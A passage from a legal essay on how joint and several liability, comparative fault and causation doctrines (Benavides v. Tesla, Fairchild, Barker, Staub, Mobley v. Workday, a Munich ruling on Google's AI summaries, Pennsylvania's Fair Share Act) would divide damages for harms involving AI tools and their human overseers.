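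Most states that abandoned the pure joint rule did not adopt pure several liability. Since Rothstein and colleagues counted in 2002, the number of states with the pure joint rule has roughly halved, while the number with pure several liability has hardly changed, though the 2002 count and the later one may classify some states differently. Legislators evidently found the complaint about small contributors persuasive but did not accept that victims should always bear the risk of insolvency. Colorado's AI law has its own relative fault rule.

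The survey also shows that, despite the usual reassurance, contribution does not always let a defendant who overpays recover the excess from whoever should have paid it. Alabama generally allows no contribution between wrongdoers unless they have a valid indemnity agreement, except in some medical malpractice cases. Outside those exceptions, a defendant with 1% of the fault could pay the entire loss and recover nothing, even from a solvent wrongdoer with 99%. Most states also deny contribution to a defendant that settles with the victim without ending the other wrongdoer's liability.

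Florida adopted pure several liability in stages. According to RumbergerKirk's *Potential Exposure Under Florida's Evolving Joint and Several Liability Landscape*, the state's 1987 statute kept joint liability for economic damages when a defendant was at least as much at fault as the plaintiff, and a 1999 amendment limited this further. The legislature removed the remaining joint liability in 2006. Under the current statute, published in the Florida Senate's *Comparative fault* (2026), a court enters judgment against each liable party according to its percentage of fault. The rule covers negligence and strict product liability, but not intentional torts or economic losses from pollution. A defendant can also ask the jury to assign fault to someone outside the lawsuit, if it identifies that person in time and proves the fault at trial.

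### The Key Largo crash

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal court applied Florida's rule to an automated system and the human who was supposed to supervise it. Tesla's Autopilot keeps the car in its lane and maintains a set speed and distance from the car ahead, but the driver must hold the wheel and be ready to take over. Tesla was the developer and the driver was the overseer, with no hospital or employer between them.

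On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his 2019 Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot engaged when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who had been standing beside the Tahoe with her.

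McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. Tesla (2025) said in its motion to overturn the verdict that the car had detected his hands on the wheel throughout the last 20 seconds and that he had braked for the same stop sign dozens of times before. The car registered the parked Tahoe only in a "shadow mode" that collected data for future features and could not brake or steer. Its automatic emergency braking could react only to the rear of a vehicle ahead in its own lane. McGee admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been watching the road. He also testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" and relied on it to step in if he made a mistake, according to Straight Arrow News' *Jury finds Tesla partially liable in deadly Autopilot crash*.

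The plaintiffs argued that the car was defective because it lacked three features:

- **Geofencing**, which would have stopped McGee from using Autopilot on a road for which Tesla had not designed it.
- **A camera facing the driver**, which would have checked that he was paying attention. The car checked only for hands on the wheel, and had previously locked McGee out of Autopilot for taking his off.
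- **Automatic braking for hazards outside the lane**, such as the parked Tahoe.

Tesla replied that of more than 70 models with driver assistance in 2019, only one had geofencing and only four had such cameras. It also said that no car then on sale could have stopped in those conditions, and that a car that braked for objects outside its lane would also brake for imaginary ones and risk being hit from behind. These points are substantial because, under Florida law, courts judge a product by the technology available when it was made.

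The plaintiffs also claimed that Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately. In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom let that claim go to trial, partly because drivers might struggle to find Autopilot's risks in an owner's manual on the car's touchscreen (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*). She dismissed claims of a manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation. On the design claims, she found enough evidence that defects in Autopilot were a "substantial factor" in the injuries. She reasoned that McGee's careless driving did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly since he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision.

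### How the verdict became $243 million

On 1 August 2025 the jury found that both the defect and McGee's negligence were legal causes of the harm. It assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. According to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict*, the jury set compensatory damages at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo, a total of $129 million. Tesla owed 33% of each amount, about $19.5 million and $23.1 million, or $42.57 million altogether.

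McGee's share came to $86.43 million. He had settled with the plaintiffs before the trial and was not a defendant in it. Several liability prevented the plaintiffs from collecting his share from Tesla, so they bore whatever part his settlement did not cover. The settlement did not reduce what Tesla owed, because Florida credits a defendant for another party's settlement only when the two are jointly and severally liable for the same damages (Hawkins Parnell & Young, *How Settlement Credits Work*).

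The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. Punitive damages punish a defendant for its own conduct, so the court did not divide them by fault. To award them, the jury had to find clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. The court told it to consider what Tesla knew of the danger, how badly Tesla had behaved and how much money it had. Punitive damages make up 82% of the $242.57 million total.

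Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025) reported that Tesla refused a $60 million settlement offer before the trial. If Tesla had owed only compensatory damages, the refusal would have saved it more than $17 million before legal costs.

### The appeal and the punitive cap

Tesla asked Judge Bloom to overturn the verdict, arguing that McGee alone was to blame. She refused in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla, as did the Chamber's coalition. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), listed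 the appeal as pending in August 2026. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems died in committee in March.

Much of the money at stake depends on how the division of fault affects the punitive award. Florida normally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. Judge Bloom measured the cap against the full $129 million, which allows up to $387 million. The Chamber would measure it against Tesla's share, which allows up to $127.71 million. In its example, a defendant with 1% of the fault for a $1 million loss owes $10,000 in compensation but could face $3 million in punitive damages under the judge's reading.

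The example is awkward for the judge's reading, but the Chamber's reading also has an odd result. The most a jury could punish Tesla for designing and selling the same car would depend on how carelessly McGee drove. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) goes further and argues that the award has no legal basis, pointing out that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. But the driver's larger share of the fault does not settle whether Tesla was grossly negligent, which the jury had to decide before it could punish the company.

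### The same crash under other rules

The table recalculates Tesla's bill. The joint and several figures leave out any credit for McGee's settlement.

| Rule | Compensatory | Punitive | Tesla's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability, as the jury decided | $42.57 million | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| Several, with the cap based on Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
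| Several, without punitive damages | $42.57 million | None | $42.57 million |
| Joint and several | $129 million | $200 million | $329 million |
| Joint and several, without punitive damages | $129 million | None | $129 million |

Excluding punitive damages, Tesla would owe three times as much under joint and several liability as under a rule limiting it to its own share. Reallocation would not have reduced the larger amount, because the jury assigned no fault to the victims and no other party remained to share McGee's unpaid portion. In a state where joint liability begins at 50% of the fault, Tesla would owe $42.57 million, as in Florida. It might well owe the same in California, since Tesla's motion describes the compensatory award as purely noneconomic.

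The $243 million total is therefore poor evidence that several liability makes developers pay heavily for their mistakes. Several liability accounted for $42.57 million of it, a third of the victims' loss. Few victims can count on punitive damages to make up the difference. The Chamber quotes a Florida court that considered such awards "all but eliminated" in product cases.

McGee was also a private individual. If the overseer is a hospital doctor, the hospital normally owes the doctor's share and is more likely than a motorist to have the money or insurance to pay it. Several liability then leaves less of the victim's loss unpaid, unless the hospital becomes insolvent.

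### When the driver is the victim

Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver. Suppose McGee had been injured instead, with a loss of $10 million, and a jury had divided the fault the same way. He could recover 33%, or $3.3 million, in a state with pure comparative fault, but nothing in most states.

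About 35 states use modified comparative negligence, according to Nolo's *Comparative Negligence*. This rule bars a claim once the victim's own fault reaches or passes about half, so a victim who was 67% at fault would recover nothing. According to Bloomberg Law's *Contributory Negligence and Apportionment of Fault*, four more states and Washington, D.C., still follow contributory negligence, which bars a victim with any fault at all but is generally no defence to a strict liability claim. Florida adopted modified comparative negligence in 2023, four years after the crash, and now bars victims who are more than 50% at fault. It exempts medical negligence claims, so a Florida patient who was mostly to blame for a missed diagnosis could still recover something from a negligent hospital.

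Supporters of the bar on recovery think that at some point people become responsible for their own injuries. In The Wall Street Journal's *Comparative-Negligence Laws & Car-Accident Claims* (2026), Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, gives the counterargument that any such line is arbitrary. A plaintiff with 50.1% of the fault gets nothing, while one with 49.9% may recover a large sum.

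This bar is separate from several liability, and switching to joint liability would not help the driver, because the recoverable loss is zero. The same defect and the same 33% of the fault cost Tesla $42.57 million in compensation when the victims are bystanders, and nothing in most states when the victim is the driver. A developer that thinks only about expected damages therefore has much more reason to worry about inattentive overseers if their mistakes injure other people, as with a scan tool used in a hospital, than if they injure the overseers themselves, as is usually the case with a diagnostic app that people use on themselves at home.

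### Blaming the person in charge

Critics of several liability say that it rewards a developer for blaming the user. Each percentage point of fault that the jury moved from Tesla to McGee saved the company $1.29 million. If the appeals court accepts the Chamber's version of the punitive cap, each point could save Tesla another $3.87 million. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes blaming the driver as Tesla's strategy in Autopilot cases. The strategy succeeded completely in an earlier trial, in which the driver who sued had been drinking. It succeeded in part in *Benavides*, where the jury assigned McGee 67% of the fault and so reduced Tesla's compensatory damages by $86.43 million. McGee had already settled, so he had little reason to contest his share in court.

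AI developers may want a human nominally in charge because that person can absorb the blame. A hospital doctor with 30 seconds per scan would serve this purpose as well as a careful one, and perhaps better. Joint and several liability weakens this incentive when the overseer cannot pay, since the developer then owes the full amount however fault is split. The incentive remains if the hospital is solvent, because the split still determines how much the developer can recover through contribution. Under either rule, a developer also gains by persuading the jury that the human was the sole cause, which was Tesla's main argument.

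Defenders of several liability reply that McGee was at fault because he was speeding and looking for his phone. If Tesla had to pay McGee's share, a developer would owe the same amount whether the human overseer was grossly careless or only slightly so. Florida also requires a defendant to prove an absent person's fault, not just assert it.

Their better reply is that a jury can count an overseer's inattention against the developer when the product encouraged it. The plaintiffs' claim about driver monitoring rested on this idea. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, examined 956 Tesla crashes and concluded that Autopilot gave drivers false confidence without enough safeguards to keep them attentive, according to Straight Arrow News. Tesla objects that the agency reached this conclusion five years after the Key Largo crash and that Autopilot met the standards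 of 2019. Still, a developer that installs better monitoring can expect a smaller share of the fault when a driver ignores it. In principle, several liability therefore rewards the developer for supporting human oversight, although paying only part of each loss may make it less careful in other ways.

The reply works only if victims can find out how the product influenced the overseer. In *Benavides*, Tesla denied having certain crash data until an outside expert retrieved it, and the judge later sanctioned the company for what Electrek reports were "willful" and "deliberate" violations. A potential award in the hundreds of millions justified that effort for the plaintiffs' lawyers. A patient who lost $1,000,000 and had no prospect of punitive damages could win at most $300,000 from a developer 30% at fault, before paying experts to examine the tool.

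## The case for holding anyone who contributed materially

A court divides a loss only among parties that caused it, and two careless parties can sometimes each escape liability by pointing to the other's error. Suppose the hospital treats a patient only when the scan tool and the doctor both flag a tumour, and both carelessly miss one. The developer can argue that a correct reading from its tool would have changed nothing, because the doctor would still have missed the tumour. The hospital can argue the same about the doctor's reading. Both are right, so neither error is a but-for cause of the loss, and under a strict but-for test the patient recovers nothing.

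A material contribution test avoids this result because it requires only that a party's wrongful conduct contributed more than trivially to the harm. A party who meets the test might owe the whole loss or only a share, and English law has included both approaches.

### From foundry dust to asbestos

In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a foundry worker developed a lung disease from breathing silica dust. Most of the dust came from hammers, and his employer had no means of preventing it. The rest came from grinders whose extraction ducts the employer had unlawfully allowed to clog. Nobody could show that Wardlaw would have stayed healthy without the grinder dust. The House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, held the employer liable because that dust had materially contributed to the disease. Lord Reid treated any contribution as material unless it was too small to count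 in law.

The employer paid in full because it had not asked the court to divide the damages, but later defendants did ask. In *Holtby v Brigham & Cowan* (2000), a worker had asbestosis, which worsens with each exposure, and had spent about half of his exposed years working for the defendant. The Court of Appeal upheld a 25% reduction in his damages.

In *McGhee v National Coal Board* (1972), it was uncertain whether the employer's failure had even contributed to the disease. McGhee cleaned out brick kilns, cycled home covered in dust because his employer provided no showers, and developed dermatitis. His doctors could say that the missing showers had increased the risk, but not that a shower would probably have prevented the disease. The House of Lords held that a material increase in risk was enough to make the employer liable.

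The House of Lords later limited this approach in *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988). A premature baby lost his sight after doctors carelessly gave him too much oxygen, but several conditions common in premature babies could also have blinded him. The Lords would not infer that the oxygen was responsible merely because it had added one more risk.

In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after several employers carelessly exposed them to it. Scientists could not identify whose asbestos had caused the cancer. Under the but-for test, every employer would have escaped liability, and each additional careless employer would have made it harder to prove the case against any one of them. The House of Lords held each employer liable because it had materially increased the risk.

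*Fairchild* left open how much each employer owed. *Barker v Corus*, decided four years later, concerned a man who had worked with asbestos for two employers, one of them insolvent by then, and also while self-employed. A majority of the Lords held that Corus owed only a share of the damages, in proportion to its contribution to the risk. Judges could estimate that contribution from how long and how heavily each party had exposed him. Lord Hoffmann thought this would "smooth the roughness of the justice", since a defendant under the *Fairchild* rule may not have caused the disease at all.

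Parliament reversed the result within three months. Under section 3 of the Compensation Act 2006, anyone liable for mesothelioma on this basis is jointly and severally liable with any others for the whole damage, and can still claim contribution. Suppose three employers created equal risks of a £300,000 loss and two have disappeared. The test for whether the remaining employer is liable is the same under *Barker* and the Act, but it owes £100,000 under *Barker* and £300,000 under the Act.

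The two rules now coexist because the Act covers only mesothelioma. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), an employer had raised a woman's risk of mesothelioma by an estimated 18% above the background level, and it had to pay in full. Its asbestos accounted for about 15% of her total risk, so under *Barker* it would have owed about 15% of the damages. In *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks* (2016), the family of a man who had died of lung cancer sued six of the employers that had exposed him to asbestos. Together, the six accounted for 35.2% of his exposure and owed 35.2% of the damages.

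### When the developer may have caused nothing

A risk-based test could matter for AI because software defects often change error rates. Suppose a well-made scan tool would miss 4 tumours in every 100, and a careless design choice raises this to 6. Each patient whose tumour was missed has a one in three chance of being among the extra cases. Without better evidence, none of them can prove causation on the balance of probabilities, so the developer pays nothing, although it caused a third of the misses. If the same choice had raised the miss rate to 9 in 100, every such patient could prove causation, and the developer would pay for all the misses, including the 4 that would have happened anyway.

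Under *Fairchild*'s entry test and *Barker*'s division, a developer with the 6% tool would owe each patient a third of the loss. Over many patients, it would pay for about as much harm as it had caused, compared with three times that much under full liability. This closer match between payment and harm is a good reason to pair the risk-based test with proportional division, at least when the developer can pay.

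English courts might refuse to go this far. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor carelessly told a man that a cancerous lump was harmless, and the delay in treatment cut his chance of long-term survival from 42% to 25%. He probably would not have survived even with prompt treatment, and the House of Lords voted three to two to refuse him damages for the lost chance.

Unlike asbestos fibres, software can be retested after the harm. An expert can run the patient's scan through a corrected version of the tool, many times if the output varies, and count how often it finds the tumour. This often shows what the corrected tool would have done. A court must still guess what a more attentive doctor would have done, so the gap in proof may mostly concern the doctor's part in the harm.

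### The American "substantial factor"

American courts developed their own alternative to the but-for test, mainly for cases in which two careless people each start a fire, and the fires merge and burn down a house that either fire alone would have destroyed. The Restatement (Second) of Torts called conduct a legal cause of harm if it was a "substantial factor" in bringing it about.

The Restatement (Third), published in 2010, dropped the phrase "substantial factor" because it had confused courts. Some judges used it to help plaintiffs who could not prove but-for causation, while others read "substantial" as an extra hurdle for plaintiffs who could. The phrase also conflated whether conduct had contributed to an injury with whether the contribution was important enough to justify liability. The Restatement (Third) instead uses the but-for test, with a separate rule for causes that would each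 have been sufficient to produce the harm.

The drafters' rule covers the hospital that requires two flags. Either miss was enough to prevent treatment, so both count as causes, and jurors do not have to judge how substantial each one was. A court therefore does not need a material contribution test to stop two careless parties from each escaping liability by blaming the other.

In *Doull v. Foster* (2021), a medical malpractice case, Massachusetts's highest court followed the drafters and gave up the substantial factor test for most negligence claims. California still uses it. Its standard jury instruction requires more than a "remote or trivial factor", which sounds like Lord Reid's test, but normally adds that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. Californian jurors therefore often apply the but-for test under the name "substantial factor".

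### Whether a human check breaks the chain

A party proven to have caused harm is not always liable for it. CLIC's *Legal causation*, a guide to Hong Kong's common law, explains that a later event can break the chain of causation if it is so independent and potent that the first wrong should no longer count as an operative cause. A developer could argue that the doctor's decision broke the chain, because the doctor was a trained professional who looked at the scan, had the power to disagree and made the final decision.

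The US Supreme Court considered a similar argument about people in *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011). Vincent Staub was a hospital technician and army reservist whose supervisors resented the time he spent on military duty. One gave him a disciplinary warning, and another later reported that he had broken its terms. Linda Buck, the hospital's head of human resources, had no hostility to the army, but she fired him after reviewing his personnel file. When Staub complained that the original warning was invented, Buck did not ask the supervisor who issued it.

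A jury awarded Staub $57,640. An appeals court overturned the verdict because Buck had looked into the facts herself instead of relying entirely on the supervisors. The Supreme Court sided with Staub. It reasoned that an injury can have several proximate causes, and that Buck's use of her own judgment did not stop the supervisors' acts from being one of them. It also refused to treat every independent investigation as a defence, since an employer could then protect itself by having an official who knew nothing of the bias read the file before each dismissal.

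An investigation helps the employer if it leads to dismissal for reasons unrelated to the biased report. If the investigator takes the report into account without establishing that the dismissal was justified apart from it, the report can remain a cause. A court could apply the same distinction to AI. A recruiter who reads a rejected application afresh and finds that the applicant lacks a required licence has an independent reason for the rejection. If the recruiter instead sees a low score, skims the application and agrees, the score can remain a cause of the rejection.

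*Staub* is an imperfect precedent for suing a developer. The supervisors meant to harm Staub, while a model's designers may not know that it is biased. The law protecting reservists required only that hostility be a motivating factor, but the federal age discrimination law requires a worker to prove but-for causation. In *Sims v. MVM* (2013), a federal appeals court held that a supervisor's bias had to meet that stricter test. The hospital in *Staub* was also sued over the actions of its own staff, whereas AI tools usually come from another company.

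The Supreme Court of Canada considered an outside supplier's liability in *Hollis v. Dow Corning* (1995). Dow Corning had not adequately warned surgeons that its breast implants could rupture inside the body. It argued that the plaintiff's surgeon would not have passed on a warning anyway. The court held that the plaintiff did not have to prove that the surgeon would have warned her. Otherwise she could have lost against the surgeon because nobody had warned him, and against Dow Corning because he would not have passed the warning on.

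### *Mobley v. Workday*

In the leading American case about an outside supplier of AI, Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, claiming that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday sells software that employers use to process job applications. Mobley, who is over 40, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them.

The court dismissed the theory that Workday was an employment agency because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. It allowed the claim that Workday was the employers' agent because they had plausibly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). In its 2024 ruling, the court contrasted this with selling a spreadsheet that an employer might use to sort applicants. *EEOC-Initiated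 Litigation* (2026), an annual review by the law firm Seyfarth, says the court ruled this way partly to avoid loopholes in liability.

In May 2025 the court let the age claim proceed on behalf of applicants across the country. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reported that Mobley had to meet only a "low bar" at that stage. Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join. According to HR Dive, Workday has also argued that the age law does not let job applicants sue over disparate impact, which occurs when a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, regardless of intent. Two federal appeals courts in other parts of the country agree with Workday on that point.

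In June 2026 the court allowed most of the latest complaint to proceed, including claims under California's employment discrimination law by people who neither lived nor sought work in the state. These plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. Workday had argued that it could not be liable under that law if its customers were not. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by lawyers who defend employers, the court rejected this argument and held that an agent can be directly liable for its own discrimination. The court dismissed a new claim about Asian American applicants and struck allegations about Workday's own hiring because the plaintiffs had raised both too late.

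No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate. Workday denies that they do and says they make no hiring decisions. Some of the alleged rejections were automatic, so the case may not settle what happens when a recruiter carefully reviews each score. The agency theory might favour Workday then, because an employer that really decides for itself has delegated less. Under *Staub*'s reasoning, careful review would help only if it produced a reason for rejection that did not depend on the score.

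### Google's users and the duty to check

In LG München I (2026), decided on 28 May, a Munich regional court rejected the defence that users could check Google's AI summaries, for reasons that could matter to other AI developers. The case concerned the summary Google displayed when someone searched for a publishing house together with the German word for a scam, which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The summary began with "Yes" and associated the publisher with subscription traps. It had mixed in other companies, although none of the pages it linked to connected them with the publisher.

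Under German law, courts can issue such injunctions against anyone who willingly contributed in any way to an unlawful harm, regardless of fault, if that person had the legal power to prevent it. Courts have partly protected search engines from this rule by requiring them to act only after someone alerts them to an obvious violation. The Munich court denied Google that protection because the summary was Google's own statement.

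The court reasoned that the chance to disprove a statement does not normally excuse whoever made it. The summary was complete in itself and contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so readers had no reason to check. The court added that the feature would lose much of its value if users had to check every link.

The judges also reasoned that excusing Google would leave a gap in protection. The publisher could not sue the linked websites, because they had never made the false claims. If Google had to remove only obvious falsehoods, the publisher would have no effective remedy against less obvious ones.

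The case is weaker authority on dividing liability because the publisher won an injunction, not damages, so the court had nothing to apportion. Google said it would appeal and called the errors "specific and narrow", according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling* (2026). *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) lists decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm that support the same conclusion under different laws. Germany's Federal Court of Justice may take up the issue through an appeal in the Hamm case.

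A developer of scan tools has a stronger argument than Google because doctors have a duty to check, but the court's remark about usefulness also applies to the developer. If the developer advertises that its tool saves doctors time, and a hospital buys it for that reason, the developer can hardly claim that it expected doctors to do a full second reading of every scan.

### What the UK taskforce concluded

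On 7 July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed panel of lawyers and academics chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. This legal statement, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, does not bind courts and covers only harm that nobody caused deliberately.

The taskforce expects the ordinary but-for test to work in many AI cases. When it doesn't, courts can use experiments with the system, such as rerunning the scan, and can read the evidence generously for a victim if the defendant should have kept records and didn't. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, gives the example of a professional who should have written down why an AI output seemed reliable. A court could therefore be more willing to believe the patient if the hospital kept no record of how the doctor used the tool.

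If proof is still impossible, the taskforce sees no reason courts could not use *Fairchild* or the separate doctrine of material contribution to damage. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* notes that courts have not applied *Fairchild* outside personal injury, so a rejected job applicant would have trouble relying on it.

Lawyers already describe the second doctrine in different ways. Mandagere says it applies only when there are several wrongdoers and the damage would not have occurred without their combined conduct. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) describes it as covering harm that "would have occurred in any event". If the patient's tumour was already untreatable, nobody's error made a difference, but only Mandagere's wording clearly rules out liability.

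*New tech old law* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) summarises the taskforce's own illustration, in which two plants carelessly discharge equal amounts of waste into a river. One uses human employees and the other an AI system, and together they push pollution over a harmful threshold. If neither discharge would have done so alone, each is a but-for cause and the special doctrine is unnecessary. The problem arises only if there is a third plant and any two discharges would cross the threshold. Each plant is then in the same position as one of the four people who poisoned the coffee.

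On legal causation, the taskforce compares an autonomous AI to a child, whose deliberate acts usually do not break the chain between a careless adult and the harm. Under this comparison, a developer cannot blame its own model, but it offers little guidance on human review because a doctor is not a child. According to a passage of the statement quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for a system's autonomous acts unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable, and much depends on how closely someone supervised the system or should have. Abungu (2026) expects the two sides to dispute how generally a court should describe the risk.

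The statement describes a further advantage for patients suing hospitals. A National Health Service trust has a duty of care that it cannot delegate to a contractor, so it can be liable for a fault in a diagnostic tool even if it took every reasonable precaution. It could then claim contribution from the developer. A patient in England would therefore usually sue the hospital first, while the EU's new product rules encourage patients to sue the developer. The taskforce thinks British strict product liability generally does not cover software supplied on its own.

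### Neither party can hide behind the other

The strongest argument for a material contribution test is that, without it, human oversight gives each party an excuse. The developer of a medical AI tool can say that the doctor should have caught the error, and the doctor can say that the tool was supposed to be reliable. If a court accepts both excuses, the patient is worse off than if the tool had worked alone, because its owner would then have been clearly responsible. Schneier similarly argues that if faulty AI excused employers from responsibility, they would have a reason to replace writers, lawyers and doctors with it even where it was no better.

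The material contribution test also gives each party a reason to be careful when it expects the other to fail, because each can still be liable for its own contribution. Under a strict but-for rule, a doctor who knows that the tool can veto a diagnosis might reasonably conclude that a careless reading carries no legal risk. A developer that knows its customers rarely look closely might conclude the same about an unclear warning.

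A defender of the but-for test could reply that most failures of oversight do not need this remedy. In the original scan example, the patient is treated if either the tool or the doctor works properly, so both errors are already but-for causes. The but-for test fails only when each error would have caused the harm on its own, or when the evidence cannot settle causation. Such cases may become more common as hospitals combine several models and require them to agree, but their limited scope is still a reason to keep the material-contribution test as an exception.

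### How many suppliers would qualify

The strongest objection is that almost every company behind an AI product contributes more than trivially to what it does. The scan tool might depend on a general-purpose model from one company, training scans labelled by another, a cloud service and a firm that connected the tool to the hospital's records. If the labelling firm carelessly mislabelled 2% of the scans, nobody may know whether the errors contributed to a particular missed tumour. A test based on contribution to risk could still make the firm liable, and under joint and several liability it might owe the full loss. *Sienkiewicz* shows that English law accepts that outcome for mesothelioma.

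Part of the objection applies equally to the but-for test. The reading would not have happened without the cloud service, so the service was also a but-for cause. In a negligence case, the cloud company is protected because it did nothing careless. The taskforce relies heavily on this kind of filter. The developer of a diagnostic tool may owe patients a duty if it should have known that the tool made harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to detect. The maker of a general-purpose model probably owes none for uses it could not foresee. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* adds that misuse by an independent bad actor breaks the chain of causation.

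These filters leave companies such as the tool's developer in what A&O Shearman calls the "squeezed middle", where their customers may refuse to accept the risk and the model's maker may refuse to share it. The firm also notes that developers could be discouraged from sending out updates to fix dangers, because the taskforce thinks a developer that has already done so is more likely to owe a duty. A&O Shearman expects the fear of claims over unfixed dangers to outweigh this, which seems likely for a company that already expects to owe a duty. A small supplier hoping to stay out of court altogether might still hold back updates.

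Legislators could also require a stronger link than "more than trivial", as Colorado's AI law does with its test of whether a system's output "materially influences" a decision. Or they could keep the low threshold and rely on the division rule to limit what each party pays. Such a limit is easier to defend for a party that may have caused nothing, such as the labelling firm, than for the developer and hospital, whose two misses together certainly prevented treatment. Limiting the labelling firm's liability to its share of the risk would keep its bill small, but it would still have to pay lawyers to argue about that share.

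## Rules that mix thresholds and shares in securities law and in Colorado's AI law

Many laws make some defendants liable for the whole loss and others for only a share of it. In Pennsylvania, which of these a defendant owes depends mainly on the defendant's percentage of fault. In federal securities law, it depends mostly on what the defendant knew. Under a failed Colorado bill, it would have depended on how a customer used the developer's product.

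### Lines at 50% and 60%

In Texas, a defendant with more than 50% of the fault owes the whole recoverable loss, and one at or below 50% generally owes only its own share. Pennsylvania and New Jersey set the threshold at 60%. These rules are meant to put the risk that other defendants cannot pay on whoever was mostly to blame, rather than on a party with a minor share of the fault, such as a city that failed to trim its bushes.

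A percentage threshold like Pennsylvania's protects victims when a minor wrongdoer is insolvent, but not when the main one is. In the scan example, the jury assigned the hospital 60% of the fault, which just meets Pennsylvania's threshold, so the hospital would owe the patient the full $900,000 and the developer would owe $300,000. If the developer is a bankrupt start-up, the patient still collects everything from the hospital. But if the hospital has only $100,000, the patient receives $400,000 in total, the same as under pure several liability.

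This tends to help AI developers wherever juries give most of the blame to the human in charge, as the Key Largo jury did.

If the victim is blameless, the loss is $1,000,000 and nobody else can pay, a defendant owes $590,000 at 59% of the fault and $1,000,000 at 60%.

### *Spencer v. Johnson*

In 2021, a Pennsylvania appeals court had to decide whether two defendants' shares of fault could be added together to reach the threshold. Cleveland Johnson, who was drunk, had hit a pedestrian named Spencer with a car owned by PJB, his wife Tina's employer. According to Bordas & Bordas' *Pennsylvania's Fair Share Act*, Tina had a history of letting her husband use the car, and PJB had done little to make sure she drove it only for work. The jury awarded about $13 million and assigned 36% of the fault to Cleveland, 19% to Tina and 45% to PJB.

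No defendant's own share reached 60%. White and Williams' *The (un)Fair Share Act* explains that, on a straightforward reading of the statute, each would have owed only its own share, which for PJB was about $5.85 million. Spencer argued that PJB was also liable for its employee's negligence, so its share should include the employee's. The court agreed, which brought PJB's share to 64%, according to the law firm Marshall Dennehey. PJB then owed the whole $13 million, including the drunk driver's 36%.

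Answering for Tina's 19% would by itself have raised PJB's bill to about $8.3 million. The remaining $4.7 million came from crossing the line.

The same addition would work for a hospital and its doctor. If a jury lists them separately and assigns 25% to the hospital's management and 35% to the doctor, neither share is near 60%, but the hospital answers for both, which total 60%. A deployer's liability in a threshold state therefore depends a good deal on its overseer's percentage, even where its own management did little wrong.

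### Where the machine's part of the fault goes

A court could not directly add an AI system's share to its deployer's, because jurors cannot assign the system a share the way they assigned one to Tina.

The jury still has to assign the blame for the tool's behaviour to someone, and its choice can matter as much as the addition did in *Spencer*. Suppose the patient is blameless, and jurors think the hospital and doctor deserve 45% of the blame and the developer 20% for specific things each did wrong. That leaves 35% that they would have liked to assign to the machine. If they give it all to the hospital, the hospital has 80% and owes the entire loss. If they give it all to the developer, the developer has 55% and the hospital 45%. Neither reaches 60%, so the patient bears the risk that either company is insolvent.

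Lior's proposal to treat an AI system as a subordinate would bring the case closer to *Spencer*. The hospital would answer for the tool's 35% as PJB answered for Tina's 19%. But Lior also allows for several principals, so the developer might have to answer for the same 35%, and a court would have to decide whether to count it towards both totals. Counting it towards both would give the hospital 80% and the developer 55%. Counting it towards only one would require a rule about whose subordinate the tool was, and the jury was already struggling with roughly that question.

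The argument for adding the tool's errors to the deployer's total is stronger when the deployer gives an agent wide freedom to act in its name, as it would an employee, than when the hospital can only switch a fixed product on or off. In both cases, the developer is responsible on ordinary principles for the part of the error caused by careless design, and *Spencer* gives no reason to shift that responsibility to the deployer.

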